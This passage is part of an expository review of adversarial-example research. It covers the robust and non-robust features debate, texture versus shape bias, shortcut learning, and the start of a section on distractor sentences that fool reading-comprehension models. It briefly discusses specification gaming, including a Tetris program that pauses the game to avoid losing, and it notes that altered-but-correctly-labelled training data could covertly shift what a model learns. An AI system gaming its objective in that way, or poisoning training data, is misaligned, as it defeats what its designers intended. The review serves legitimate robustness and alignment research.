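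A second version of the experiment was harder. It labelled every image as the next class on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and dogs "frog". The visible shape of a cat now predicted the label "deer" perfectly, so a network that learned from shapes would call every cat in the test set a deer. To do well on the test set, a network had to ignore shapes and learn from the alterations.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on nine broad classes from ImageNet |
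|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on the shifted CIFAR-10 labels gave the correct label for 43.7 percent of the test pictures and the shifted label for 16.2 percent. It had therefore relied more on the invisible alterations than on the shapes, although both predicted the labels during training. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations by attacking a robust network instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8 percent of the test pictures and the shifted label for 65.5 percent. Small changes chosen to fool a robust network apparently contain little that another network can use.

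Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the shifted set. The designs that learned the most from it were the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples from the original network. This result supported their view that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar features.

### Two possible worlds

The group described two possible worlds. In the first, adversarial examples are bugs. They change a picture in ways unrelated to the classes, and the network behaves badly because it has never had to handle such inputs. Better training, with less overfitting, might remove them. In the second, adversarial examples are features. The change that makes a network label a dog as a cat is related to cats, and the network does exactly what its training rewarded.

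If adversarial examples exploited only meaningless patterns, a network trained on the mislabelled pictures would learn nothing useful. Suppose an attacker adds a meaningless pattern to a picture of a dog, and the original network gives that pattern so much weight that it classifies the dog as a cat. A second network trained on such pictures can learn to associate the pattern with the label "cat". But real cats don't have the pattern, so the second network would do no better than guessing on real photographs.

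This result favours the misalignment reading on the first of the report's five questions, because the errors come at least partly from features that help on ordinary data. It also explains why a network can have excellent test accuracy and still be easy to attack. But the network learns these features because of the dataset and the choice to reward accuracy alone, and an engineer can change both. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants robust models will have to build human preferences about features into training.

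### The leakage objection

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who had written the paper, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). One comment, by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, argued that robustness should mean more than resistance to small changes.

Goh's other comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), questioned whether the network trained on random labels had learned from non-robust features. An attack that pushes a picture towards "truck" might also add faint traces of the features people use to recognise trucks. These traces would be too faint to notice in any one picture, but a network could learn from them across 50,000 pictures.

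Engstrom and colleagues explained in their reply how this could happen. If a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.1, the feature is robust, because the attacker can't come close to reversing it. If labels are then assigned at random, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack moves each of these pictures towards "cat", which raises the average to 0.1. The robust feature, which was useless under random labels, now weakly predicts the right label.

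Goh measured the leakage using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on these features and the random labels classified 23.5 percent of the real test images correctly. Goh compared this with an overall accuracy of 88 percent, but that figure is for ImageNet. The overall accuracy for CIFAR-10 was 63.3 percent, so leakage may account for more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. More complicated robust features could leak more.

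The shifted labels don't have this problem. In the same example, every cat has the label "dog", and the attack can lower the feature only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature is still strongly associated with the wrong label. When Goh repeated the test on the shifted set, accuracy was 6.8 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on the shifted set. Engstrom and colleagues said they had built the set with this objection in mind. The 43.7 percent accuracy on the shifted set is therefore much better evidence than the higher figure of 63.3 percent.

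### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that some adversarial examples exploit features that are useful for classification, while others are just bugs. Projected gradient descent follows the gradient towards the target class, so it adds features of that class to the image. An attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may add some blue, since planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran designed an attack that avoids such features.

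The method uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten others of the same design, $f_i$, trained from different random starting weights. At each step, the attacker moves the picture in the direction

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\big]\Big)$$

The first term makes $f$ more likely to choose the target class, and the second makes the other ten networks more likely to keep the correct label. A real feature of planes would influence all eleven networks, so the attack has to exploit some peculiarity of $f$ alone.

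Such peculiarities were easy to find. With the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value, the attack fooled $f$ 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for the standard attack. But only 0.8 percent of its examples made a newly trained network choose the target class, compared with 52.1 percent of the standard attack's.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the standard attack's examples got 23.7 percent of real test pictures right. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples got 2.5 percent right and gave the shifted label 75.9 percent of the time. It could learn only the visible shapes, which were paired with the wrong labels.

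Even in the standard version of this test, the network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4 percent against 23.7 percent). Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite, using a different network and a different limit on the attack. A network can learn from the invisible alterations in both set-ups, but whether it relies on them more than on visible shapes seems to depend on such details.

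Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features to exploit. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with slight random noise, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values run from $-1$ to $+1$, and a simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture, because fitting the wrong labels had forced the network to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical pictures. The adversarial examples therefore came from overfitting rather than from useful features. Early stopping, an ordinary training practice, prevented the problem, and a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

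Engstrom and colleagues replied that their claim was that fixing bugs won't be enough, because the useful non-robust features will remain. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, and promised to make this explicit in the paper. A footnote in the revised version mentions Nakkiran's examples. They added that Nakkiran's attack supports their explanation of transfer, because the examples that don't transfer also contain nothing another network can learn.

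Nakkiran's results rule out the strongest version of the features account, in which every adversarial example reverses a useful feature. They don't rule out the weaker version, in which only some do. The weaker version is the one that matters for the misalignment reading, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

### Problems with the definition

The exchange weakened the formal definition of a non-robust feature more than it weakened the experiments. Goh pointed out that combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For example, the sum of a measure of furriness and a meaningless pixel pattern still predicts cats, but an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing the pattern. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it.

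Engstrom and colleagues accepted Goh's point about the theory, but said that the shifted labels rule out mixtures of real and meaningless features as an explanation of the results. An attack on such a mixture would change only the meaningless part. A network trained on the altered pictures would then learn to associate real furriness with the wrong class and fail on the test, which did not happen. Goh agreed that the experiment shows a distinction the definition misses, and called a better definition an open problem.

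Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the second network was copying the first, a process called distillation. He showed that a network can also learn from unaltered pictures that carry another model's wrong labels. The authors replied that they had proposed exactly this copying of features, and that it would not have helped the second network if the features were useless. For example, a moderately good model may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a second model trained on that mistake learns the same true association.

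Nakkiran noted that an attacker could use the same method, altering only the training pictures and leaving all their labels correct. Because the set-up is symmetric, a network trained on these pictures would shift its labels by one class 43.7 percent of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A person who checked the training set would find clear pictures with correct labels. Inspecting data by eye is therefore a poor guide to what a network will learn from it, which matters for any plan to make systems safe by choosing their training examples carefully.

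### Are the features really alien?

The non-robust features might be accidents of a dataset, unrelated to the objects pictured, or small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tried to find out which. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features were worth learning. They then tested them on pictures filtered through a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

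Networks trained on random labels classified 21 to 24 percent of the filtered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, where guessing gives 10 percent. Networks trained on shifted labels, which avoid the leakage problem, scored 11 to 14 percent. This is only slightly better than guessing, but the shapes were paired with the wrong labels, which should have pushed the score below 10 percent. On nine ImageNet classes, networks trained on shifted labels scored 22 to 24 percent, where guessing gives 11 percent. The evidence for some overlap is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker for CIFAR-10 than the random-label scores suggest.

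Springer and colleagues concluded that the features look meaningless mainly because an attack shows them in isolation. They also found that attacks designed against a slightly robust network fooled ordinary networks more often than attacks designed against another ordinary network. The difference was especially large when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. This fits their view, since features that overlap with recognisable objects should be the ones different networks share.

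Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They trained networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, with ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, and with three methods that do not. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The researchers then added a linear classifier to each network and measured its accuracy on real pictures.

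Each kind of feature was scored by its worst result across four training methods, with each result measured as a fraction of the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. With supervised training alone, the original paper's results had put the two almost level, at about 0.85 and 0.82. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

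Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This contradicts the 2019 paper only if "useful" means more than helping to predict labels, which the features do and which is all that Ilyas and colleagues had claimed. The finding supports both sides of the larger dispute. Those who see adversarial examples as evidence of misalignment would expect models to learn patterns that serve the training objective and little else. But if the patterns depend so much on the objective, changing it might remove them, which fits the view that the defect is narrow. Li and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training across several methods.

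*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust features throughout medical and biological images, which makes it less likely that they are an accident of CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) found unaltered test photographs that robust networks classify better than ordinary networks do, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on these images even without an attacker.

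### Sorting bugs from features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. For each network they attacked, they trained four others of the same design from different random starting weights. They measured how far the combined answer of these four moved between the original picture and the altered one, then divided this by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks also treat the altered picture as a member of the new class, so the attack has changed a shared feature. A score near 0 means the attack works only on its target, which makes it a bug.

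The answer depended on the size of the change. These are the results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, counting only attacks that succeeded:

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful changes exploited bugs, but almost none did at the usual size limit. This result is consistent with both sides of the 2019 exchange. Bugs are plentiful, as Nakkiran said, but a standard attack that is allowed to make large enough changes will alter features instead.

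The scoring treats anything several networks share as a real pattern in the data, but networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, could also share a mistake. Crawford and colleagues offered two checks. Networks trained on examples that don't transfer learned almost nothing about real pictures, as Nakkiran had found. They also applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes to the altered pictures. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95 percent of the time, while 86 percent of the non-transferring ones went back to the correct label.

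Different training methods reduce the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly, reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 percent. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, the same as with ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. With sharpness-aware minimization, the network therefore had fewer bugs but equally fragile features, which is close to what Engstrom and colleagues had predicted.

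The evidence from filtered pictures has held up less well than the evidence from relabelled ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiments and got 62.0 percent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 percent with shifted ones, compared with the original 63.3 and 43.7 percent. But their network trained on pictures filtered through a robust network kept only 2.0 percent accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8/255, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness in such networks under stronger attacks. At 4/255, a network trained with labels kept 12.4 percent accuracy, and one trained by contrastive learning kept 0.2 percent.

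Filtering the pictures does not prevent bugs, so bugs might have explained this gap. But Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8/255 changed shared features, so the network had again learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed to lack them. Their explanation draws on the overlap that Springer and colleagues described. If recognisable features are partly made of fragile ones, no filter can remove the fragile features and keep the recognisable ones. A cleaner dataset alone therefore probably won't fix the problem, which counts against one hopeful version of the narrow reading.

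Salvatore and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the features account is complete. They extended their measurements to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" spanned more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available directions, while real photographs spanned about 20. A caption of random letters gave a set just as large. No photograph belongs under such a caption, so useful features of a class can't explain that set, and bugs seem a more likely explanation. However, these images started as random noise and could change without limit, so they may differ from real photographs altered slightly to fool a classifier.

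Robust networks did better in the same tests but remained far from human perception. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the set for a class still spanned about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures by the same measure. Most images drawn from these sets looked like noise, but for a few classes with the smallest sets, starting from random noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

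### Opposite lessons for alignment

Zack M. Davis, writing for readers interested in AI alignment in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), found the experiment encouraging. Davis thought that the transfer of adversarial examples between models counted against the obvious first guess, that gradient descent is a crude method that leaves random errors wherever it has no training data. Davis wrote that, on the account of Ilyas and colleagues, gradient descent is "too smart", not "too dumb", because it found every pattern that predicts the label, and the designers had failed to specify which patterns they wanted.

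A failure to specify what a network should do is easier to correct than a defect in how it learns, and adversarial training is a way to specify it. Davis's main evidence that adversarial training works came from Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who adversarially trained networks on photographs and then attacked them. Their attacks altered the photographs more than usual, by a straight-line distance of up to 30, but this was still small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two photographs. The alterations also changed what people reported when they saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Davis took this as a sign that the trained networks relied on much the same features as human viewers, and so as modest evidence for Christiano's side of the exchange with Yudkowsky.

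In a 2023 review, Stephen Casper, who studies how to interpret the inner workings of networks, called the same experiment strong evidence for the features account. Nakkiran's attack needed an extra term to avoid features, which suggested to Casper that bugs are the exception. Casper also warned that if networks get much of their accuracy from patterns that mean nothing to people, explanations that people find intuitive will leave out part of what the networks do, and may never give a full understanding of them. Ilyas and colleagues had similarly warned in 2019 that forcing an explanation to look sensible may hide features the model uses.

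The two conclusions are compatible, because Davis was asking whether training can remove the unwanted features, and Casper was asking whether people can understand a network that still has them. Springer and colleagues' results make Casper's worry somewhat less serious, since people might be able to interpret fragile features that belong to recognisable objects.

A reader replying to Davis raised a harder problem for the optimistic view. Adversarial training needs a rule for what the attacker may change and a correct label for every altered picture. With photographs, researchers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. The reader asked what the equivalent would be for a powerful system that searches for the best possible future, with no obvious limit on what it might propose. Someone would have to judge each proposal, which would be slow and expensive, and human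 judgement may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

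## Texture against shape: the cue-conflict experiment and shortcut learning

In the relabelling experiment of 2019, the alterations were too faint for anyone to see what the second network had learned from them, but other unintended features are easy to see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that standard image classifiers recognise a cat mainly by its fur, while people go by its outline. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across a picture and were then the usual design for image classifiers. ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

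### A cat with an elephant's skin

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the textures of another. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, all from the same 16 classes. Four well-known networks had classified every picture correctly, so if a network later called a cat with elephant skin an elephant, a poor starting picture couldn't be the reason. The researchers made five pictures for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all, and left out the 80 in which shape and texture agreed.

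Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then calculated the shape bias, which is the share of answers that matched the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture.

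| Classifier | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

When the researchers asked another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, the group still showed a substantial shape bias.

The percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested six networks on the 1,200 cue-conflict pictures, and each network gave one of the two expected answers for only 669 to 877 of them. The networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs instead of using style transfer. People and standard networks clearly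 differ, but the size of the difference depends on how the pictures are made.

### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the bias. Two of them had already built networks that use only small patches of a picture and can't relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70.0 percent of the time. If local texture is enough for this accuracy, ordinary training does little to make a network learn outlines.

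To remove the texture cue, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the brushwork is unrelated to the label, but the outlines mostly survive. The small-patch network reached only 10.0 percent accuracy on it. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent when trained on the originals. The training and test pictures were made with different style-transfer methods, so the network hadn't just adapted to one method. The ResNet-50 design can therefore learn shapes, and the texture bias came largely from the training data.

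The network trained only on repainted pictures classified 60.2 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the network trained on the originals. Training on both sets and then on the originals alone raised accuracy to 76.7 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that the shape-biased network handled noise, low contrast and other distortions absent from its training much better than the ordinary network did. Their results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 common corruptions such as snow and blur, are less clear. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent but was no more robust on average than the ordinary one, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7 (lower is better). It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur and on changes in brightness. The score improved, to 69.3, only with training on both ordinary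 and repainted pictures, so the gain may owe as much to the variety of the training pictures as to shape. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) makes the same objection, calling it "only a hypothesis" that more shape bias causes more robustness.

### Shape bias under attack

Geirhos and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial perturbations. There was some reason to hope the shape-biased network would resist them, since a change too small to see can disturb a fine texture but can't move the outline of a cat.

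Later tests did not support that hope. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, using the one-step fast gradient sign method with a maximum perturbation of 16/255. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 17.1 percent, and that of the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was 5.6 percent.

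Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, made a broader comparison of 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design and differed only in their training. They used a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool. Five of the 48 show how loosely shape bias and resistance to attack are connected:

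| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| A newer recipe for ordinary training | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% |

The network trained with the newer recipe relied on texture even more than the ordinary one did, yet was twice as accurate under attack. Training jointly on original and repainted pictures raised accuracy under attack slightly, to 22.5 percent. Adversarial training raised it much more, and networks that balanced shape and texture did best.

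Li and colleagues had also argued for a balance between shape and texture. People can't reliably tell a lemon from an orange by outline alone, so a network that ignores texture lacks a cue that people use. They trained on pictures with conflicting cues and mixed labels, so that a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, for example, was labelled 80 percent chimpanzee and 20 percent lemon. The resulting ResNet-50 kept 27.4 percent accuracy under their one-step attack. But another training method in the same comparison reached 41.0 percent while making the network worse at recognising repainted pictures, so even here the extra resistance needn't come from using shape. One-step attacks are weak, and stronger ones would probably lower all these figures.

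It is easier to show that adversarial training increases shape bias. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three network designs. On average, the ordinary versions matched the shape about 25 percent of the time and the adversarially trained versions about 67 percent. Adversarial training smoothed many of the networks' filters, and a direct test in AlexNet showed that the smoother first-layer filters blocked pixel-level noise. Deeper units in the adversarially trained networks mostly responded to simple colours and textures rather than whole objects, and to fewer kinds of input than units in the ordinary versions. A high shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network has humanlike concepts of objects.

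Training on paintings may have failed to help because the network learned to find outlines from sharp edges. Paintings are full of fine detail, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the network's trouble with blur. An attacker can easily tamper with fine detail, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that only networks making almost no use of it reached the highest accuracy under attack. If this explanation is right, a network can use the feature its designers intended and still detect it in a fragile way. That is a problem for the version of the narrow reading in which better data fixes the defect, because the paintings corrected the visible bias but the vulnerability remained.

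### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and several of his co-authors later argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) that texture bias belongs to a much larger family of failures. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions, where the intended rule would still work. Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern but no better than guessing on pictures that didn't, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

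They sorted possible rules into four levels according to how widely each rule works.

| Where the rule works | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|
| Nowhere reliably | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| On the training pictures only | Memorise each picture |
| Also on new pictures of the same kind | Go by position, or count white pixels, since the stars are larger |
| Also on pictures of a different kind | Go by shape |

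Shortcuts are on the third level. An ordinary test set can expose memorising, but it can't show whether a model uses position, size or shape, because all three give the right answers. Only pictures for which the rules give different answers, such as the cat with elephant skin, can do that.

The review's examples extend beyond texture. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass miss them on a beach. BERT, a language model, did better than chance at choosing between arguments by relying on the word "not". Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names didn't fix this, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Similarly, rats that seemed to tell a maze's walls apart by colour were smelling the paint. These cases support the claim that learned systems use unintended features in many domains, though none of them involved an attacker.

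Geirhos and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a result of shortcut learning. The qualification is needed because not all adversarial examples exploit third-level features. Non-robust features belong to that level, since they predict labels on ordinary test pictures and fail under attack, but the quirks that Nakkiran's attack exploited were of no use on any real picture.

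The rule a network learns depends on its design, data, loss function and optimization method. A convolutional network, for instance, would not have learned the positions of the stars. Engineers can therefore block a known shortcut in several ways, as the narrow reading would suggest, but they have to know about it first. According to the review, simply enlarging a dataset rarely removes shortcuts.

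### An X-ray classifier and a paused game

The review explicitly links shortcuts to reward hacking. It says that reward functions for systems that learn by acting often contain unexpected shortcuts, and gives the example of an algorithm, described by Tom Murphy in 2013, that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted.

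| | Pneumonia classifier | Tetris algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted | Detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays | Good play |
| What the measure rewarded | Agreement with the labels on scans from certain hospitals | Not losing |
| What the system did | Identified the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and used its rate of pneumonia | Paused the game |
| When the failure showed | On scans from new hospitals | At once |

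The pneumonia classifier and the Tetris program both did well on a measure that stood in for what people wanted, but by unintended means. The analogy is limited because only in Tetris did the unintended method score better than the intended one. A classifier that really detected pneumonia would have matched the labels better than one that mostly recognised hospitals, but training produced the worse classifier because it was easier to learn. In Tetris, the measure itself was wrong, since pausing scored better than playing well. Even a good player eventually loses, while a paused game is never lost.

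The remedies differ for the same reason. Scans from many more hospitals would make the token a much less useful clue. More games of Tetris would only confirm that pausing works, so someone would have to change the objective. Amodei and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they said reward hacking could persist with unlimited data. But the contrast isn't absolute. On scans from the original hospitals, even an excellent classifier could score slightly better by taking each hospital's pneumonia rate into account, so the measure does reward some use of the shortcut there.

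The two gaps also have different origins. The link between hospital and disease was already in the training data, and the classifier had no influence over which scans it received, whereas the Tetris algorithm paused the game itself. People worried about optimization pressure find the Tetris case more troubling because a system that can take more actions has more ways to reach states its designers never considered. By Christiano's distinction, the X-ray classifier's failure is benign, while the paused game is a small, harmless example of a malign failure, since the algorithm did the wrong thing competently. But the X-ray failure was harder to notice, because the classifier looked successful until somebody tried it elsewhere, while anyone watching the screen could see that the game had stopped.

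So classifier shortcuts show that a system can score well while using an unintended rule, but they don't show that a system will seek out situations where scoring well differs from doing what was intended. The two problems combine when the objective is itself a trained network, as with the cleaning robot rewarded by a network's tidiness score.

The review also advises researchers not to credit a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour. The same caution applies to crediting it with goals. A network that detects hospital tokens has learned a correlation, and nothing about the case suggests that it has a goal.

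### Adversarial examples as a worst case

Hendrycks and Gilmer had similarly treated adversarial examples as part of a wider problem in their 2019 comment on the relabelling experiment. They wrote that models fail on changed data because they rely on superficial correlations, and that researchers who study such changes already accepted this. On this view, an adversarial example is the worst case, found by searching for the small change that most disrupts those correlations, and researchers should expect adversarial examples in any model that also makes errors on noisy inputs.

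Hendrycks and Gilmer's most striking evidence came from an experiment without adversarial attacks. Researchers had filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only the finest detail, so that they looked plain grey to a person. Models trained and tested on these pictures still classified half of them correctly. Hendrycks and Gilmer also pointed out that adversarial training can do harm. In one test it cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7 to 55.3 percent, and they concluded that the trained models had merely become biased towards different superficial statistics. They wanted the field to use harder and more varied tests instead of fixating on small perturbations.

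Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the relabelling experiment, agreed that small perturbations are only a fraction of the changes that matter. But they replied that most people had seen sensitivity to noise as a bug that better models would fix, and had not traced it to useful features.

Gavrikov and Keuper's results complicate the idea of a common cause. Across their 48 networks, scores on most non-adversarial tests, including those using sketches and corrupted photographs, tended to rise and fall together. Accuracy under attack was unrelated to most of these scores. If one set of superficial correlations caused all these failures, a network that relied on fewer of them should have done better on both kinds of test. Progress on ordinary cases has not reliably carried over to attacks, though Hendrycks and Gilmer may still be right that an attack is the worst case of a general weakness.

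### People looking at adversarial images

If adversarial perturbations had no effect on people, that would support the claim that networks see in a fundamentally different way. Earlier research had found that people may respond to large alterations that contain clear hints of a shape. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments at Google DeepMind with much smaller alterations.

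The researchers took a picture, such as a vase of flowers, and made two altered copies, one that a network labelled "cat" and one that it labelled "truck". The researchers then asked volunteers which copy was more like a cat. Neither looked anything like a cat, and the volunteers typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. But they chose the "cat" copy reliably more than half the time, the rate expected if the alterations had no effect on people. This held even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Further experiments ruled out several less interesting explanations.

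The effect is slight. It appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and they still saw a vase where the network classified the image as a cat with high confidence. Even so, some of what an attack adds must be meaningful to human vision, as Springer and colleagues' finding of overlap between fragile and recognisable features suggests. The attacks were also designed for networks, because an attacker can compute a network's gradients but not those of a volunteer's brain. The experiment therefore measures how well attacks on machines transfer to people, and leaves open how vulnerable people would be to an attack designed for them. This limitation matters for any plan that uses human judgement as the final check on a system's output.

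### Texture bias in newer models

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues found much the same texture bias in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection, as in networks trained on ImageNet. Larger models have moved towards shape. Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier studies in which shape bias rose with the amount of training data, including a 2023 paper on a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others. But more data doesn't always increase shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional pictures had a shape bias of 21 percent, the same as the ordinary ResNet-50.

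Models that combine vision with language also lean towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer written questions about pictures, including LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Their answers to a neutral question were often close to their answers when asked to attend to shape. Asking about texture changed their answers more, with little loss of accuracy. These models evidently detect both cues, and the wording of the question affects which one they rely on.

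Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. A network's choice between conflicting cues doesn't show how much it uses each cue in an ordinary photograph. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much the networks depended on each. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Newer training methods and designs, including vision transformers, reduced this reliance considerably. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

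The older result still appears in small models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained on a reduced version of ImageNet mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks that also learned from language followed shape much more often.

Texture bias has therefore varied with the data, the network design and the training method, much as the narrow reading would predict. Its decline is weak evidence about adversarial examples, however, because the network with the strongest shape bias among Gavrikov and Keuper's networks was also one of the easiest to fool.

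## Added sentences and other attacks on language and speech models

Programs that answer questions about text can take shortcuts, much as image classifiers do. By 2017 the best programs scored 84.7 on a standard reading test where people scored 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each passage, and the average score of sixteen published programs fell by more than half.

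### The wrong quarterback

The test, SQuAD, has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph, and the program has to pick it out. The score, F1, measures how far the chosen words overlap with the right ones, from 0 to 100. Here is one of Jia and Liang's examples, with the passage shortened:

| | |
|---|---|
| Passage | Peyton Manning, who played at 39, is the oldest quarterback in Super Bowl history. The record used to belong to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. |
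| Question | "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" |
| Program's answer | John Elway |
| Added sentence | "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." |
| Program's new answer | Jeff Dean |

The added sentence looks a lot like the question, but it is about a different event and gives nobody's age, so Elway is still the right answer.

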